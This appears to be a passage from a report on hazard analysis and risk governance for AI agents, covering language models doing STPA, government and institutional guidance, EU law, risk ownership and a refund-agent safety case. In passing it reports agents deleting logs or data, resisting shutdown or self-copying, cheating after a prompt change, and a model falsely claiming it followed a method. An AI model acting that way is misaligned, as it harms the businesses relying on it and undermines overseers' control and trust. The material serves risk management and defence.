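Early attempts to find hazards with language models went badly. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation at MIT, ChatGPT's output listed failures of a satellite's components as hazards, yet included an assurance that it had followed the method. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini performed STPA and FRAM on their own. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four models were valid.

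Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported better results. They had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and reviewers judged 39 correct and useful. The reviewers gave the same rating to 49 of 50 loss scenarios, but their standard was generous. They approved 22 scenarios about hazards that the prompt had included from unrelated systems, such as a satellite failing to collect data. The brake example also comes from a public handbook, which may have been in the model's training data.

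A language model's suggestions are most useful when someone can easily check them. *ACaM* (2026) describes a tool that combines a language model with a program that reads an agent's source code. In 43 real agents, the tool found 123 paths by which an attacker might run code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists. A claim that customers will stop reading confirmation requests is much harder to check.

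The order of work also matters. Siddique argues that engineers who read a model's list first will spend most of their time checking it and too little looking for hazards it left out. Suppose a system has 20 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 12 and a model 10. If the two work separately and their omissions are independent, they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the hazards and find 16. If the engineer instead starts from the model's list and finds only two of the ten hazards missing from it, they find 12 in total, no more than the engineer would have found alone.

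These figures are invented, and Siddique offers a theory but no experiment to test it. The theory does fit the evidence that reviewers anchor on a coding agent's explanation. Anchoring could also have shaped the four patterns of weakening safeguards described earlier. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used a language model to suggest candidate patterns and loss scenarios, and warns that this can skew what analysts consider.

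The best test would give trained teams the same system to analyze, some with a language model and some without, and count the real hazards each team finds. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, comes closest to this with a small manufacturing example. Its structured workflow using a language model took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but produced a less complete analysis than experts working alone. For now, a company should have its engineers write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, then use the model to look for gaps.

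### Checking links and consistency

Models are better suited to checking an existing analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the hazard and loss in each of 75 pairs from the handbook's examples were linked. It found every link the handbook listed and proposed others, some of which looked right. For example, it linked needless radiation exposure of a bystander to injury to a bystander, which the handbook did not.

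A model that suggests too many links is still useful, because an engineer can reject a false link in a minute, while a missing link can hide a hazard. But the test covered only short lists of losses and hazards. In an analysis with 320 scenarios, rejecting false links could take days.

Models are less reliable at noticing that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) documents this weakness in models that check clinical notes. A model checking a hazard analysis has the same problem with hazards that nobody wrote down. Ordinary code can find an empty cell in a table but not a controller that the engineer forgot to include in a diagram.

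### Judging severity and acceptability

The evidence is weakest for letting a model decide how serious a hazard is. SAFARI's models often rated risks too low. In the study of clinical notes, models rated some facts too high, and a clinician agreed with only three of their seven "critical" ratings. A company therefore cannot correct a model's ratings by always moving them up or down one level.

Severity depends on circumstances that the model may not know. A refund sent to the wrong person is a nuisance for a large retailer, but it could put a customer in danger if it reveals their address to a violent former partner. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, warns of plausible numbers that nobody has reviewed. A model can still help by listing the facts that a severity rating depends on, such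 as the largest possible payment, but a person who knows the business should assign the rating.

Even accurate ratings would not settle whether a risk is acceptable, which remains the company's decision.

### When the agent and the analyst share a model

Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds trusts any email that quotes a valid order number. If a model from the same family does the hazard analysis, it may also treat such emails as trustworthy and omit the hazard that a fraudster has copied the number. The agent's mistake and the gap in the analysis would then have a common cause.

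Using a different model reduces such shared errors but does not remove them, as with agents that vote. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for small models answering factual questions, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models.

Switching to another supplier may help less with larger models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Correlations between forecasting errors overstate the problem, though, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models that differed in how they produce text. These groups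 gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

None of these three studies tested hazard analysis, so the size of the effect in hazard analysis is unknown. Using a second model family is a simple precaution, but the company will learn more from sources that do not depend on a model, such as its own incident records and the staff who used to handle refunds.

### Differences between human analysts

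Defenders of these tools can reply that people are inconsistent too. Siddique accepts that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) gave nine people questions about industrial maintenance, and any two of them chose the same answer 55% of the time on average. There were 12 questions that all nine got wrong, and at least three-quarters of the 29 models tested got five of those right. The nine had limited specialist experience, so the result is weak evidence about experts, but many companies deploying agents have no safety experts either.

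Human teams can also get the whole method wrong. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system. The project had not addressed 57 of 70 items in a new standard for the method. The engineers were talented but had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training and a facilitator for the first project. Both work in this field, so they have an interest in the advice, but they cite a US Air Force team that followed it and finished an analysis in one to two weeks.

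Whether a model does better than people therefore depends on which people a company has. A model's list may well be better than an untrained team's, and is certainly better than no list. But a company can combine the findings of five engineers who disagree, whereas five copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same hazards.

A company can compare a language model with its engineers on its own systems. It could describe a system as it was the day before an internal incident, give the description separately to two engineers and a model, and check which of them listed the hazard that caused the incident. A famous accident would be a poor choice because the model's training data may include accounts of it.

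## Government guidance on adopting agents and who owns the risk

Somebody in the company has to act on the results of a hazard analysis, and governments have begun to advise on how. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026) and CISA on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

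The guidance is not law. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses suffered by people who rely on it.

### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Category | What goes wrong in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits a purchasing agent's broad access and approves payments |
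| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an out-of-date approval |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
| Structural | Agents overload the system by handing tasks back and forth, then accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs do not show which one caused the error |

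The categories overlap, so they are more useful as prompts for finding hazards than as headings in a risk register. The PocketOS deletion, for example, fits at least three of them, because the token was too powerful, the API deleted data immediately and the agent guessed.

### Matching the recommendations to hazard analysis

The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, grouped mainly by whether a company is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. The table rearranges the main ones by the steps of hazard analysis.

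| Step | What the agencies recommend | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Define losses | Anticipate what could go wrong and how it would affect operations | Which losses matter most |
| Identify hazards | Model threats, and apply STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec | What the control structure looks like and which actions are unsafe |
| Analyse risks | Classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and test agents in a sandbox | Which scales and estimates to use |
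| Evaluate risks | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | What counts as low risk |
| Treat risks | Limit permissions, isolate agents, require human approval for high-impact actions and prepare a rollback | Which safeguards to put in place first |
| Accept residual risk | Define risk ownership in company policy | Who accepts the risk, and up to what amount |
| Monitor and review | Log all actions, and widen or reduce autonomy as evaluations come in | Which results should trigger a change |
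| Investigate incidents | Use CAST to find causes across the whole system | Who leads the investigation |

The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is more workable if read as a limit on what an agent may do alone. Taken literally, it would rule out the retailer's refund agent, which reads customers' orders and pays out money. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents were never involved in such actions.

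The agencies do not rank their safeguards by effectiveness, and some are weaker than they look. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve the action, but those agents may all make the same mistake. A retailer would get more protection from ordinary code that compares each refund with the order.

### The Berkeley and Singapore frameworks

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile grades agents from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where users only observe. Under the profile, agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, full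 activity logs and role-based permissions. The profile also focuses more than the six agencies do on agents that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that some of the profile's checkpoints come too late. If a person reviews the agent after a set number of API calls, a harmful call may already have gone through. This objection is only partly fair, because the profile also calls for human review of high-risk actions and checks on an agent's plan before it starts. The paper also objects that stopping one agent does not stop the others to which it has delegated work, which is harder to answer. It promotes a rival list of 48 controls.

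Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance. The framework is probably the most practical of the three documents for an ordinary company. It lists factors that raise the impact of a failure, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that raise its likelihood, such as autonomy and contact with outside content. IMDA also prefers fixed limits outside the model to instructions in a prompt, which agrees with the order of preference in MIL-STD-882E.

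In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos turned such factors into rules by scoring each type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the other 10%. Password resets and access requests are in the first group because Dayos considers them fully reversible. But a company should also ask whether it can reverse the loss an action causes, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it again will not recover any data the impostor has copied.

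### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding requirement for hazard analysis. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, but does not prescribe STPA or any other method. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for eight listed areas of use, including hiring and credit scoring, but left the risk-management duties unchanged. These duties would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to a retailer's refund agent.

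A company that uses somebody else's system normally has lighter duties than the provider. It takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on the system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A company that starts using a general office agent to rank job applicants could therefore take on these duties without buying a new system.

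The AI Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues that the amendment only delayed them, so companies should not count on lighter duties when the delay ends. Data protection, banking or product safety laws may impose separate duties, which a company has to check for its own sector.

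### Who owns each hazard

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) uses the case as an example of disputed ownership.

Engineering teams usually assign ownership by component, so one team owns the payment service and another owns the website. Iyer argues that agent failures often occur between components, and proposes a named owner for each of five "surfaces" where this happens. The table adapts the proposal to the refund agent.

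| Surface | Owner | Warning signal | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Payments engineer | The tool does something other than what its description promises | Disable the tool or return to a tested version |
| Sequence of actions | Customer service manager | The agent refunds an order that nobody returned | Stop the run and suspend the workflow |
| Handoff to accounting | One person named jointly by customer service and finance | Refund amounts or numbers change sharply | Pause both systems and correct both sets of records |
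| Model | AI engineer | Answers to test requests get worse | Return to the previous version after checking what depends on it |
| Unannounced changes | Operations engineer | A supplier's version or behaviour changes | Freeze the agent until somebody has reviewed the change |

The handoff needs a joint owner because returning to an older model does not undo what other departments have already done. If a faulty version approved 40 refunds, accounting may have recorded them and customers may have spent the money. Iyer gives Robodebt as a public example of a failed handoff. This Australian government scheme treated averaged income estimates as exact figures and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts.

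Iyer's evidence for the five owners is thin. Iyer scored how well three types of team would detect, contain and escalate failures in 15 scenarios. Teams with autonomous agents had poor coverage in five scenarios, while the other two types had poor coverage in none. Adding owners for three of the surfaces removed all five gaps. But Iyer defined the teams with autonomous agents as lacking those owners, so the result largely follows from the definition, as Iyer acknowledges. Three experienced managers recognised most of the scenarios from practice, but nobody observed real teams. Still, naming an owner takes little effort, and published AI policies often assign nobody to such roles.

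### Who accepts the risk and who can stop the agent

The proposal does not settle who accepts the residual risk. Somebody other than the hazard's owner should accept it, because a person who built a safeguard may overrate it. The US Department of Defense has more senior officials accept higher risks, and a company can do the same based on expected losses. The head of customer service might accept expected losses of up to $5,000 a year, and the head of finance anything above that. The written acceptance should give the amount, the version of the agent and an expiry date.

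More people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it. Anybody on duty in customer service or finance should be able to revoke its payment credential without waiting for authorisation. Revoking the credential also stops any other agent that uses it. Agents with their own credentials have to be stopped separately, so the company should keep a list of them.

Berkeley's profile divides escalation into three tiers. Software monitors routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. At the retailer, software could retry a failed payment, a supervisor could review an unusual refund the same day, and suspected fraud could go straight to the head of finance. These triggers should depend on what the agent did, because a wrong refund may produce no error message if every tool call succeeded. If nobody is available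 to approve an action, IMDA advises denying it by default.

### When to reopen the analysis

A simple rule is that the owners of the affected hazards must review the analysis before anyone gives the agent a new model version, tool, permission or group of users. They can use the links between constraints, hazards and losses to find the parts that depend on the change, so they do not have to redo the whole analysis.

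| Change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| New model version | Whether the old test results and alert thresholds still apply |
| New tool | Whether data or money can now leave by a path that the limits do not cover |
| New permission | The largest loss that the agent could now cause |
| New group of users | Who can now give the agent instructions, and what they could gain by deceiving it |

IMDA adds other triggers, such as worse performance, a change in the business or a new legal requirement. It suggests a light review for minor changes, a full review for material ones and an immediate new risk assessment for critical ones. It gives a refined prompt as an example of a minor change, but in Vaid's experiments a single sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating. A prompt change should therefore count as minor only after the agent has passed its usual tests again.

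The rule does not work for changes the company does not know about. Iyer recommends detecting changes instead of relying on a record of them. The retailer could send the agent the same 50 test requests every night and alert the operations engineer if its decisions differ from those of the previous night.

### Raising a refund agent's limit

Suppose the refund agent is allowed to approve refunds of up to $200, and clerks handle anything larger. Customer service wants to raise the limit to $1,000. An engineer can do this by changing one number, but the higher limit is a new permission, so it reopens the hazard analysis. The figures below are invented.

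The first thing to check is the largest possible loss. Ten minutes of faulty refunds, one every two seconds, could now cost the retailer $300,000 instead of $60,000. That moves the loss from "negligible" to "marginal" on the scale in MIL-STD-882E. A cap of $20,000 a day in the payment service would limit the loss in both cases. But the agent would reach the cap after 20 of the largest refunds instead of 100, so managers may want to raise the cap in the busy weeks after Christmas, which would be another new permission.

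The next step is to compare the cost of the agent's ordinary mistakes with the cost of using clerks. Clerks handle 2,000 refund requests a year between $200 and $1,000. At six minutes each and $40 an hour, this costs $8,000 a year. The agent processes 300 such requests from the archive without a wrong refund. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 20 wrong refunds a year costing up to $20,000. After 1,500 clean tests on different requests, the upper bound falls to 0.2%, or four wrong refunds a year costing up to $4,000. Only the larger test supports the change, because it puts the possible loss below the $8,000 cost of the clerks.

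The archive cannot show how fraudsters will respond. A false claim for $900 used to reach a clerk and would now reach only the agent. The retailer could have the payment service hold every refund above $200 until the warehouse has scanned the returned item. Claims that a parcel never arrived should stay with the clerks, because those customers have nothing to return.

Other agents may also depend on the old limit. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. If the retailer changed only the support agent, it would promise some customers refunds that the revenue-protection agent would then block.

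The head of finance might then accept the new limit for scanned returns, keep the daily cap and set a review after three months.

### A safety case for the new limit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It uses the results of a hazard analysis to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable, in enough detail for others to challenge the reasoning. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

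An outline for the refund agent might look like this:

```
CLAIM: The agent is safe enough to approve refunds of up to
$1,000 on items that the warehouse has scanned
│
├── 1. Ordinary mistakes cost less than the clerks' time
│      Evidence: 1,500 different past requests, no wrong refund
│
├── 2. No fault or fraud can cost more than $20,000 a day
│      Evidence: engineers used the agent's credentials to try
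│      to exceed the cap, and the payment service refused
│
├── 3. Staff can stop the agent and correct its mistakes
│      Evidence: a timed drill on a copy of the system
│
└── 4. The evidence still describes the agent in use
       Evidence: version records and nightly test requests
```

The main claim depends on all four supporting claims, so a reviewer should try to disprove each one. The first fails if new products lead to requests unlike those in the archive. The second fails if the agent can also issue store credit through a tool that has no cap. The third may hold only for refunds that the bank has not yet paid out. The safety case should record these doubts, how the company dealt with them, and who accepted any that remain.

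### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise. A retailer could easily assume its agent is safe because it has paid refunds for a year without trouble.

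A single approval is also less informative for an agent than for conventional automation. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that approving conventional automation amounts to approving its behaviour, because engineers can list in advance what it will do. Engineers cannot do this for an agent, so a board that approves one in June may know little about how it behaves in October.

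The best reply is to connect the document to the agent's permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends turning risk principles into mechanisms that a company can enforce. Telukunta and colleagues propose adapting the error budget, which engineers who run large online services use to set how much failure they will tolerate in a given period. They would apply an error budget to an agent's decisions and reduce its autonomy as it uses up the budget.

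For example, a clerk could recheck a random 100 of the larger refunds each quarter. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the clerk will find two or more wrong refunds in only about 2% of quarters. Finding that many would therefore be good evidence that the first claim in the safety case is false, and the payment service could return the limit to $200 until someone finds the cause.

A safety case should also be longer when the possible loss is larger. The refund agent's safety case might take three pages, while one for an agent that only tells customers the shop's opening hours needs a paragraph.
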